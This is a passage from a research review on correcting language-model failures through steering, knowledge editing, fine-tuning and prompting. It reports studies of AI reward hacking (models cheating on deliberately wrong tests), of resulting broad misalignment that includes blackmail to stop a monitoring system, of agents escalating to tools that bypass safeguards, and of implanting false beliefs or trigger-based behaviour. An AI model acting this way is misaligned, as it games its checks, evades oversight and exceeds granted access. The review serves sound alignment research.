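Steering also counts as a "success" here if it changes the output, whether or not the output becomes more accurate. One vector pushed the model towards answering "9" to sums with different correct answers. In a demonstration, a vector made from examples that already supplied "Paris" led Gemma-2-2B to place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". The vector worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer that many experimenters would choose by default.

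Accessibility was low exactly where the model was wrong, which is the more relevant result for repair. The correct token ranked first for 47–95% of the prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, depending on the subject, but for at most 17% of those it got wrong. Some of this difference is inevitable, since the late layers nearly determine the output. Even so, a good average score for a subject doesn't guarantee corrections on the questions the model fails. Liu adapted the test to overthinking and found the same warning sign. A measure based on the logit lens identified overthinking errors 58.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the probe.

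### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve behaviour on average while making it worse on many inputs. If a steering vector raises the probability of the desired behaviour by 20 points on 60 inputs and lowers it by 10 points on 40 others, the average still rises by 8 points. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which standard vectors moved behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. A developer who wants to correct a particular failure therefore can't rely on the average.

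Azizi and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a few directions along which the model is very sensitive to small changes in the steering vector. They chose a token that signals each behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and measured how its log probability changes as the vector changes slightly. The response is smooth along most directions, but along a few "sharp" ones, where the second derivative is large, a tiny change causes large swings that differ from one input to the next. The later layers amplify these sharp directions whether or not they are related to the behaviour.

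Their remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions:

d' = d − Pd

Here P is the projection onto those directions. The removed part usually contains only 1–5% of the original vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector points in almost the same direction. Yet when Azizi and colleagues steered with the removed part alone, it had the opposite of the intended effect on 53–100% of inputs across all 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 tests on longer replies, with 50 replies in each test.

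If other researchers can reproduce this, some of steering's failures come from how people make vectors rather than from a limit of steering itself. The method should help most with real tendencies, and the four behaviours tested were sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. It would not solve the problem Buchan found, because a cleaner push towards disagreement would still make the model more likely to disagree with true statements.

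### Models that resist steering

McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B occasionally recovered from off-topic steering, most often at moderate strengths, where it had drifted but could still write coherently. Stronger steering led to repetition and fewer recoveries.

When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of replies. Prompts can therefore counteract steering vectors. A system prompt that asks for careful self-checking might weaken a vector that the developer added for a good reason, because the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. However, these experiments tested only distracting vectors, not useful ones.

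Fine-tuning on invented examples of self-correction made an 8-billion-parameter Llama restart its answers more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, switching off 26 features associated with staying on topic reduced successful self-corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them.

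Larger models may also be harder to steer away from facts they have learned. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes an informal test in which Google's Gemma 3 models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between activations for "owl" and "hawk". Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl", while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

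The test used one simple kind of vector and a handful of questions, so the trend with size is only suggestive. The post's author suspects that larger models retrieve facts through more layers, with more redundancy, so a single intervention can't override them. A commenter suggests that the vectors were too crude for larger models. The choice of layer could matter too, as it did for Billa's Paris vector. If the author is right, steering larger models will be less likely to corrupt facts they have learned, but also less useful for overriding falsehoods they have learned well.

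## Fine-tuning and knowledge editing

A language model's weights hold both its stored facts and its tendencies, so changing the weights could in principle repair either kind of failure, but it is hard to change one without changing the other. A developer may want to correct a wrong date without changing how cautious the model is, or to train the model to be more careful without making it forget dates.

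### Writing one fact into a matrix

Many knowledge-editing methods descend from Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. To find it, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

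1. Run the model normally and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carries information the model needs for the fact.

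Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, feed-forward output accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

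Suppose an editor wants to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME does this in three steps.

1. Compute the key k\*. The editor puts "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, records what enters the second feed-forward matrix at the last token of the name, and averages the recordings.
2. Find the value v\*. An optimiser adjusts a vector until the model answers "Paris" when that vector replaces the matrix's output. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not turn into something else.
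3. Change the matrix W so that it turns k\* into v\*:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which the editor estimates from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common. If C were the identity matrix, the update would be the simple one given earlier. Suppose instead that each key has two numbers, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k\* is (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). An input of (1, 0), the more common direction, receives 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, compared with 50% under the simple update. An input of (0, 1) receives 80% instead of 50%. The edit still has its full effect on k\* but disturbs common inputs less.

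On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the share of target answers from 22.2% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning a single layer raised it to 99.6%, so this score is little help in judging which method is better.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

It seems natural to edit a fact wherever causal tracing finds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by how far the probability p of the new answer rose:

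rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing was a poor guide to which layers to edit. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, and an early or middle layer was still a better choice than the layer chosen by tracing.

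A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running total, so a large enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute, wherever the old fact is stored. If so, an edit may mask the old fact rather than remove it from the weights.

### Edited facts on realistic questions

Knowledge editing should be an ideal repair for informational failures, but it may work much less often than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing sets. They edited in the right answers to questions that a model had got wrong, then asked those questions again. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of them correctly, averaged over six editing methods, whereas earlier tests had reported about 96%.

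| Method | Old test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (restricted fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT (ROME for many facts at once) | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND (a second network writes the update) | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
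| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Most of the gap comes from two features of the old tests. The first is teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer so far and has it predict only the next token, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. The second is that the program cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer. With Llama-3-8B and no instructions in the prompt, 95.4% of ROME's edits passed when the program cut the reply off there, but only 47.8% passed when the model had to stop by itself. In one case, a model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

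Many of these failures are therefore no longer informational, because the model states the new fact but then spoils the answer by continuing. The edit may have damaged the model's tendency to stop, though an unedited model can ramble too. Yang and colleagues' strict test is the right one for a user, who sees the whole reply, while the old test is a better measure of whether the edit stored the fact in the weights.

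After 1,000 edits, applied one at a time, ROME and MEMIT were useless. Under ROME's formula, an edit with key k₂ also changes the output for an earlier key k₁, by an amount proportional to (C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁. One such change may be negligible, but a thousand add up, which may explain the failure. The edits also damage facts that nobody edited. GRACE avoids this damage by keeping edits outside the original weights, but its edits almost never showed up in realistic answers.

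Repeated editing does not always cause collapse. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and added earlier edits to the facts that each new batch had to protect. With most of the nine methods they tested, the edited models still gave the new answer to over 90% of prompts on three of four datasets. However, the test prompts matched those used for editing, which made this test easier than Yang and colleagues'.

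Liu and colleagues then added "not" to the prompt. Suppose an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A model that has learned the new fact should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also reversed the edit, teaching the model that her language "is not English" and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer after MEMIT edits.

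| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

These methods edit the model's processing at the last token of the subject's name, which helps explain the result. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can take the "not" into account.

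Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on every dataset, but the 6.2% figure for Wiki-Counterfact doesn't fit that description. Models may also handle negation badly for facts they learned in ordinary training, and testing them on such facts would show how much of the problem is due to editing. The reversed edits are a clearer failure, because telling a model that something is false made it say that thing four times out of five.

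A true-or-false test supports the same conclusion. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of Multi-Counterfact prompts with the new answer, but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements to be true. On ZsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. Every statement was true according to the edits, so the Multi-Counterfact score of 37.3%, well below 50%, suggests that the model often still judged by the old fact. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Xie and colleagues in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to their original answers, as we would expect if an edit hides the old fact without removing it.

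Evidence on the logical consequences of edits is more limited. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. After successful edits, one model scored 0.33 and another 0.50 on questions about what followed from the new fact. These scores are very uncertain because only nine and eight edited facts, respectively, had such questions.

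### Training on documents that assume the fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning is much less targeted. A developer has one model write thousands of news reports, textbook passages and articles that take a fact for granted, then trains another model on them as if they were ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents per fact mixed with as many ordinary web pages. It compared the method with AlphaEdit, which was developed from ROME, and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts.

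One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that has absorbed this, rather than just learned to repeat it when asked about cakes, should also use it when writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. AlphaEdit mostly failed such tests, although it was used for a task it was not designed for, with each story split into many one-sentence edits. Prompting and document training did well.

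Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in three ways. They told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue with them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

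Implanted false facts were less robust when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it recognised the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. An implanted fact can therefore guide behaviour in one setting and not in another.

In tests of six false facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of making the model reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently weakened its belief in them. Reasoning can help a model recall a stored fact, but these results suggest that it helps much less against a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly, and that correcting it requires outside information.

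Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether the model learned them from documents or was given them in a prompt. A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama that could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It found one for most of the falsehoods. The exceptions, all from document training, were every fact about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Separating a falsehood from genuine knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because a probe might pick up quirks of style in the generated documents.

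The method works best on facts about events after the training data ends, where a developer is filling a gap. These are also the most relevant facts for repair. Correcting a falsehood that is well established in the model might be harder, because the model will give the truth a low probability. But the rest of what the model has learned usually agrees with the truth, which should help. Slocum and colleagues tested the opposite case, replacing truths with falsehoods, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

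Training a model on documents about a single false fact can teach it that fact but also make it worse at telling real things from fictional ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether things such as Hogwarts were real or fictional. They took the average probability of "real" for 24 real things and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. Training lowered this score but hardly changed scores on three general benchmarks.

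Their own method avoids most of this damage by leaving the fact out of the weights. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many invented facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. Then they put a fact that was not in the training data in the tag and asked about it. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of replies, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

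The tag supplies the information, and the training changes the model's tendency to treat the tag's contents as its own knowledge. Part of the gain is only that the trained model no longer mentions the source. The original model often went along with a fact but said where it came from, which for most users is not a failure. It was also easier to argue the trained model out of the resulting beliefs than out of beliefs produced by training on each fact separately.

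### New facts and the habit of guessing

A developer can also teach facts by fine-tuning on questions and answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

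During training, a new true fact and an invented one look alike, since both are confident answers that the model's existing knowledge does not support. Training on either can teach the model that particular fact, make it more likely to state things it has no basis for, or do both. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two findings that fit this account. When a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, it imitates the replies given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. The names it learned as answers also become more probable in contexts where they are irrelevant.

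If a fact and the habit of hallucinating are separate, a model should be able to learn the fact without the habit. Preventative steering attempts this by adding, during training only, a vector that steers the model towards the unwanted trait, in this case hallucination. Because the vector already makes the model more likely to state unsupported things, training has less need to change the weights in that direction. Removing the vector after training removes this added tendency, and the weights should keep mainly the facts.

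Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 facts from after its training data ended, each written as 20 different question-answer pairs. They measured hallucination on unrelated questions (scored from 0 to 100), accuracy on new wordings of the taught facts, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Before training, the model got about 6% of the new facts right, and its hallucination score was around 20. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts to 93% but made the model hallucinate more. Steering the fine-tuned model away from hallucination during inference brought the score back to about 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and general knowledge declined substantially. Preventative steering also resulted in a score of about 20, but with 79% accuracy on the new facts and almost no loss of general knowledge.

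The model lost no information in the drop from 93% to 37%, because its weights were the same. The vector stopped it from expressing facts it still held, partly by making it more reluctant and partly by damaging its general performance. The 14 points missing with preventative steering are harder to interpret, because the weights are different. The model may have learned fewer facts or become less willing to state them.

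This is some of the best evidence that developers can partly separate the two kinds of change. But it comes from one fairly small model, the hallucination score is based on only 20 questions, and testing with reworded versions of the taught questions does not show whether the model can reason with the facts. The researchers also tried preventative steering on harmless training data, where it reduced hallucination and sycophancy to nearly zero with little effect on MMLU scores. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, it would not show whether the model had started declining open questions that it could answer.

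The form of the training text also affects how well a model learns the facts in it. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents implanted facts better than training on paraphrases of one description. In another experiment, a model wrote varied study material from Wikipedia pages and trained on it. It scored 66% on difficult factual questions about those pages, compared with 16% after training on the pages themselves.

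### Training a tendency

Teaching a model a tendency may require a much simpler change to the network than teaching it many facts. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on 288 choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes or one that might get 1,000 or none. One copy learned to choose the safe options and another learned to choose the risky ones. LoRA additions at every layer reached 97% accuracy on held-out choices, and a small addition at a single middle layer did about as well.

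The researchers then ran the safe copy and the original model on a Wikipedia passage about poetry and compared the edited block's outputs at each of about 90 tokens. Apart from the first token, the difference pointed in nearly the same direction every time. Although a LoRA addition can vary with the input, this one had learned to add almost the same vector regardless of the text. Training a single vector directly, without LoRA, produced even higher accuracy. Fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector, which supports the view that at least some tendencies amount to a constant vector added to the model's activations.

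The trained models could also describe themselves. The risky copy rated its own appetite for risk as high, although nothing in its training had mentioned this. This self-description may be another effect of the same vector rather than a separate fact the model had learned. The vector was closely associated with words such as "cautious" in one direction and "thrill" in the other, and the effect was much the same when the researchers reworded the questions so that they were no longer about the model.

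The researchers also trained a constant vector to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Since the vector was always the same, it must have worked by changing how the model attended to the phrase. A constant vector can therefore have context-dependent effects, which the simple log-odds formula for steering leaves out. This result is preliminary, because a variant of the experiment worked much less well.

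It is easy to train a model to choose the riskier of two options, because every choice is clearly either the riskier or the safer one. Habits such as checking one's work are harder to train. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small models to verify their answers, admit uncertainty and accept corrections, using examples written by larger models. In a first evaluation, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 14.6% to 29.9%.

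The gain appeared because a limit on reply length had mostly been cutting off the original model's replies. When Sadasivan doubled the limit to 1,024 tokens, the original model scored 36% and the trained one 28%. An apparent gain in awareness of uncertainty also vanished when the same judge scored both models under the same instructions. The trained model had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it was no better at correcting itself. When told that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in 7.5% of cases, down from 10.5% before training.

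The score of a larger Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a different test. The model had learned to write essays about code, because 89% of the example replies were essays. Sadasivan then fine-tuned a Gemma model of about 2.3 billion parameters on French cooking. The share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the training examples contained the right facts. The examples all had the same tone and layout but different content, so the style was easiest to learn.

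Before any training, this Gemma model sounded confident in 53 of its 58 mostly correct answers and 38 of its 42 poor ones, or about 91% of each, so a reader could not judge from its tone whether to believe it. This is a clear dispositional failure, and nothing Sadasivan tried repaired it. Damping selected attention heads did not help, and neither did a probe meant to predict which answers were wrong, since its AUROC fell from 0.683 on the first set of questions to 0.516, close to chance, on new ones.

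None of these models had more than 2.3 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better, although uniform training examples could cause trouble at any size. A forum post titled *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash, a frontier model from Google, on chats that displayed the desired traits. The traits carried over robustly to situations unlike the training data. Sadasivan's results are better read as a warning to evaluators that a model that writes "let me check" may not be checking anything. They do not prove that fine-tuning cannot change habits.

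### When narrow training changes broad tendencies

A trained tendency sometimes spreads much further than the developer intended. The best-known example, which *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes, comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained models only to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

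Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran, and the prompt hinted at how. Earning the reward without doing the task is known as reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere. Its misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. In five training runs, the models that learned to cheat ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that did not learn to cheat showed no comparable rise.

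Changing the training prompt prevented the spread. When the prompt described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, has a similar logic to preventative steering. In both, a prompt or steering vector outside the weights accounts for the unwanted behaviour during training, so the weights need not change in a way that makes the model misbehave in general.

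Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could have the same effect. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to adopt the belief. It spoke well of reward hacking in direct questions, in related tasks and under hostile debate, and it approved more of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

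Supplying information to change a tendency had therefore made the tendency worse, even though the model repeated and defended the information. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that the documents strengthened this link while changing what the model said about it. Before any reinforcement learning, the documents had also made the model somewhat more likely to act against the monitoring system.

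Implanted beliefs can change the effect of later training when they don't conflict with an association the model already has. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not associate reward hacking with this kind of reasoning, and learning to cheat did not make it reason this way. After training on the documents, learning to cheat made the model significantly more likely to justify its moral choices by their consequences.

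The contrast between the two experiments is suggestive, but they differ in more than whether an old association existed, because one tried to prevent a broad change in behaviour and the other tried to produce a narrow one. Both used a single model and a single set of programming problems. The documents also contained very little text compared with the model's original training data, at about 200 million tokens in the main experiment. A larger collection, or one about the specific ways of cheating, might have worked better.

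## Prompting with facts and prompting with instructions

A prompt can state a fact, give an instruction, or do both, so researchers have to test facts and instructions separately to find out why it works. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that had to choose between tools.

### Tools with more power than the task needs

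A tool's privilege is the authority it gives an agent, such as permission to edit one record or a whole database. If two tools can do the same job, the one with less privilege is safer, because a mistake will do less damage. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents use more privilege than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task, five turns and six tools, any one of which can complete the task alone. Three are standard tools, and three are "risk" tools with broader access or fewer safeguards. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. Risk tools work on the first call.

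The benchmark mainly measures premature escalation, which means calling a risk tool before trying all three standard ones. Six of the eleven models tested did this in over 30% of scenarios. Errors made it more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a risk tool before trying any standard tool in 5 scenarios, after one standard tool had failed in 13 scenarios, and after two had failed in 35. General safety training did not reliably reduce premature escalation. It cut a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of premature escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

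Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. In one, the user asks the agent to make Marcus Thorne the reporting manager of Sarah Jenkins. The standard tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One risk tool writes directly to the employee database and bypasses the checks. Another forces the change through an IT console, and the third uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. There were five conditions:

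1. **Nothing.** The agent got a general system prompt and the tool descriptions.
2. **Information.** Each description also ended with a privilege label, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a standard tool or "administer, cost 8/10" for a risk tool. A sentence in the system prompt explained the labels.
3. **Instruction.** The system prompt asked the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry the tool or try others at the same privilege level.
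4. **Both.** The agent got the labels and the instruction.
5. **Irrelevant metadata.** Each description ended with a typical response time in seconds.

The agent was free to use any tool in every condition. The largest improvement was in Qwen3.5-397B:

| Condition | Premature escalation | Delayed escalation | Completed without a risk tool | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
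| Information | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |

Adding information cut premature escalation by 19.3 percentage points, but most of those runs shifted to delayed escalation, in which the agent tries all three standard tools once and then uses a risk tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5 with no added text tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a risk tool. With the labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same risk tool. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, and the retry worked.

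The benchmark's main measure therefore makes information look more effective than it was. The share of scenarios completed without a risk tool is more useful:

| Model | Nothing | Information | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
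| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's low scores are partly due to the scoring method. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Llama completed fewer tasks when any text was added. After an error, it called nonexistent tools in 96 scenarios with nothing added, 296 with the labels and 173 with the irrelevant metadata. The irrelevant metadata did not significantly reduce premature escalation in any model, so the labels' effect wasn't just due to longer descriptions.

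The two smaller Qwen models used risk tools mostly after a tool failed. When Parkinson and colleagues let every tool work the first time, these models used a risk tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Errors raised these rates by 48.5 and 57.5 percentage points. The increases were 34.2 and 44.1 points with the labels, and 25.9 and 21.0 points with the instruction. The researchers did not run this comparison on the larger models.

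### Failures that need a fact and a tendency

The results allow a rough estimate of how many failures were mixed, meaning that they needed both repairs, if neither the labels nor the instruction spoils a run that would otherwise have succeeded. On that assumption, the labels alone repaired about 3% of scenarios in Qwen3.5 and the instruction alone about 21%, so at most 24% could be repaired by either one alone. The two together repaired 32%, so at least 8 or 9% needed both. The same calculation gives about 10% for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the combination did worse than the instruction alone, so there is no sign of mixed failures in their results.

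An agent can more easily follow an instruction to use the least powerful tool if it knows which tool that is, but this knowledge doesn't help if the agent has no preference for that tool. In Qwen3.5, though, most of the improvement came from the instruction alone. Some of that may have been because the instruction also advised retrying. Retrying solves every scenario in this benchmark, so an instruction that only asked for less privilege might have helped less.

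About half of Qwen3.5's runs still failed when it had both. These are not necessarily capability failures, because the model only had to call a standard tool again. A prompt may be too weak to change a tendency. Training can change it more directly, and Yang and colleagues' training method cut premature escalation in Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, the labels and the instruction cut premature escalation from 56.6% to 16.2% without any training, though the agent still used a risk tool at some point in 63.4% of scenarios.

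### Whether a label is only a fact

"Cost 9/10" is not a purely neutral fact, since people usually try to keep costs down. If the label also suggests a preference, then the information condition changed the agent's tendencies as well as its information. Parkinson and colleagues tried other labels on 100 scenarios with the two smaller Qwen models:

| Label | Change in premature escalation, Qwen3-8B | Change, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
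|---|---|---|
| Privilege class and cost | −13 points | −16 points |
| Privilege class only ("administer") | −13 | +1 |
| Cost band only ("low", "medium" or "high") | −16 | −23 |
| Short description of the tool's effect | −6 | +5 |
| Class and cost, with 30% of costs random | −15 | −11 |
| Response time | +4 | 0 |

The margins of error are about 9 points, so only the larger differences mean much. In Qwen3-8B, the class worked as well as the full label, so the word "cost" was not essential. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, only labels with a cost had a clear effect. The word "cost" may have suggested a preference, or the scale may have made the tools easier to compare. Testing a scale with the same numbers but a more neutral name, such as "scope", would help separate these explanations.

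The labels may also have given the agent little new information. The database tool's description already said that the tool bypassed the usual checks. If a model has the information that its context plainly states, then the label on a tool like this one was mainly a reminder, and the failure was more dispositional than the condition's name suggests.

Labels still helped when some of their costs were random. This is encouraging because real labels will contain mistakes, whereas the correct costs in this experiment perfectly separated standard tools from risk tools in every scenario. But an agent that uses labels can also follow a wrong one, so the labels need to come from a source that an attacker cannot edit.

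### Facts in tool results

An instruction can't make up for a fact the agent can't see. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. An agent that cancels one without asking may cancel the wrong person's flight. The researchers varied what the search returned. Averaged over 36 older models, agents went ahead in 79% of runs when the search showed one reservation and gave no sign of the other. They went ahead in 54% when it showed one but gave a count of two, and in 20% when it listed both.

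Agents that saw the count already had the relevant fact, and most could report it when asked separately. Adding a prompt line that limited them to actions the user's words authorised cut the rate at which they went ahead from 54% to 9%. For these agents, the failure was dispositional. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead when they saw the count, even without the extra line.

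When the search hid the second reservation, however, the newest models went ahead in 93–100% of runs, which was an informational failure. The added line made older agents more cautious in this condition, but it made them almost equally cautious when there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must act equally often in both, at least until it asks the user a question. An instruction can make it ask every time, but can't make it ask only when there is a second reservation.

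In another test, users asked an agent to delete a folder or close an account, and a tool result showed that it was still in use. The 27 agents tested went ahead in 67% of runs, but in only 28% when the user added a false statement such as "It is empty". They also looked up the contents about three times as often in those runs, apparently because the statement gave them something to check. But adding "There is only one" to the reservation requests raised the share of runs that went ahead from 65% to 78% among 18 agents.

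### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Models usually answer from what the prompt states, even when they have learned something different. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98–99% of the time, DeepSeek V3 96%, and Llama 4 Maverick 85%.

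Models adopted the false answer less often when they had already answered the question themselves. Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to it in 85% and 84% of these cases, and in about 71% for the best-known third of subjects. But without the false sentence, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to switch from.

The instruction made a much larger difference. Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge.

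| Model | False answers, "only the document" | False answers, "your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
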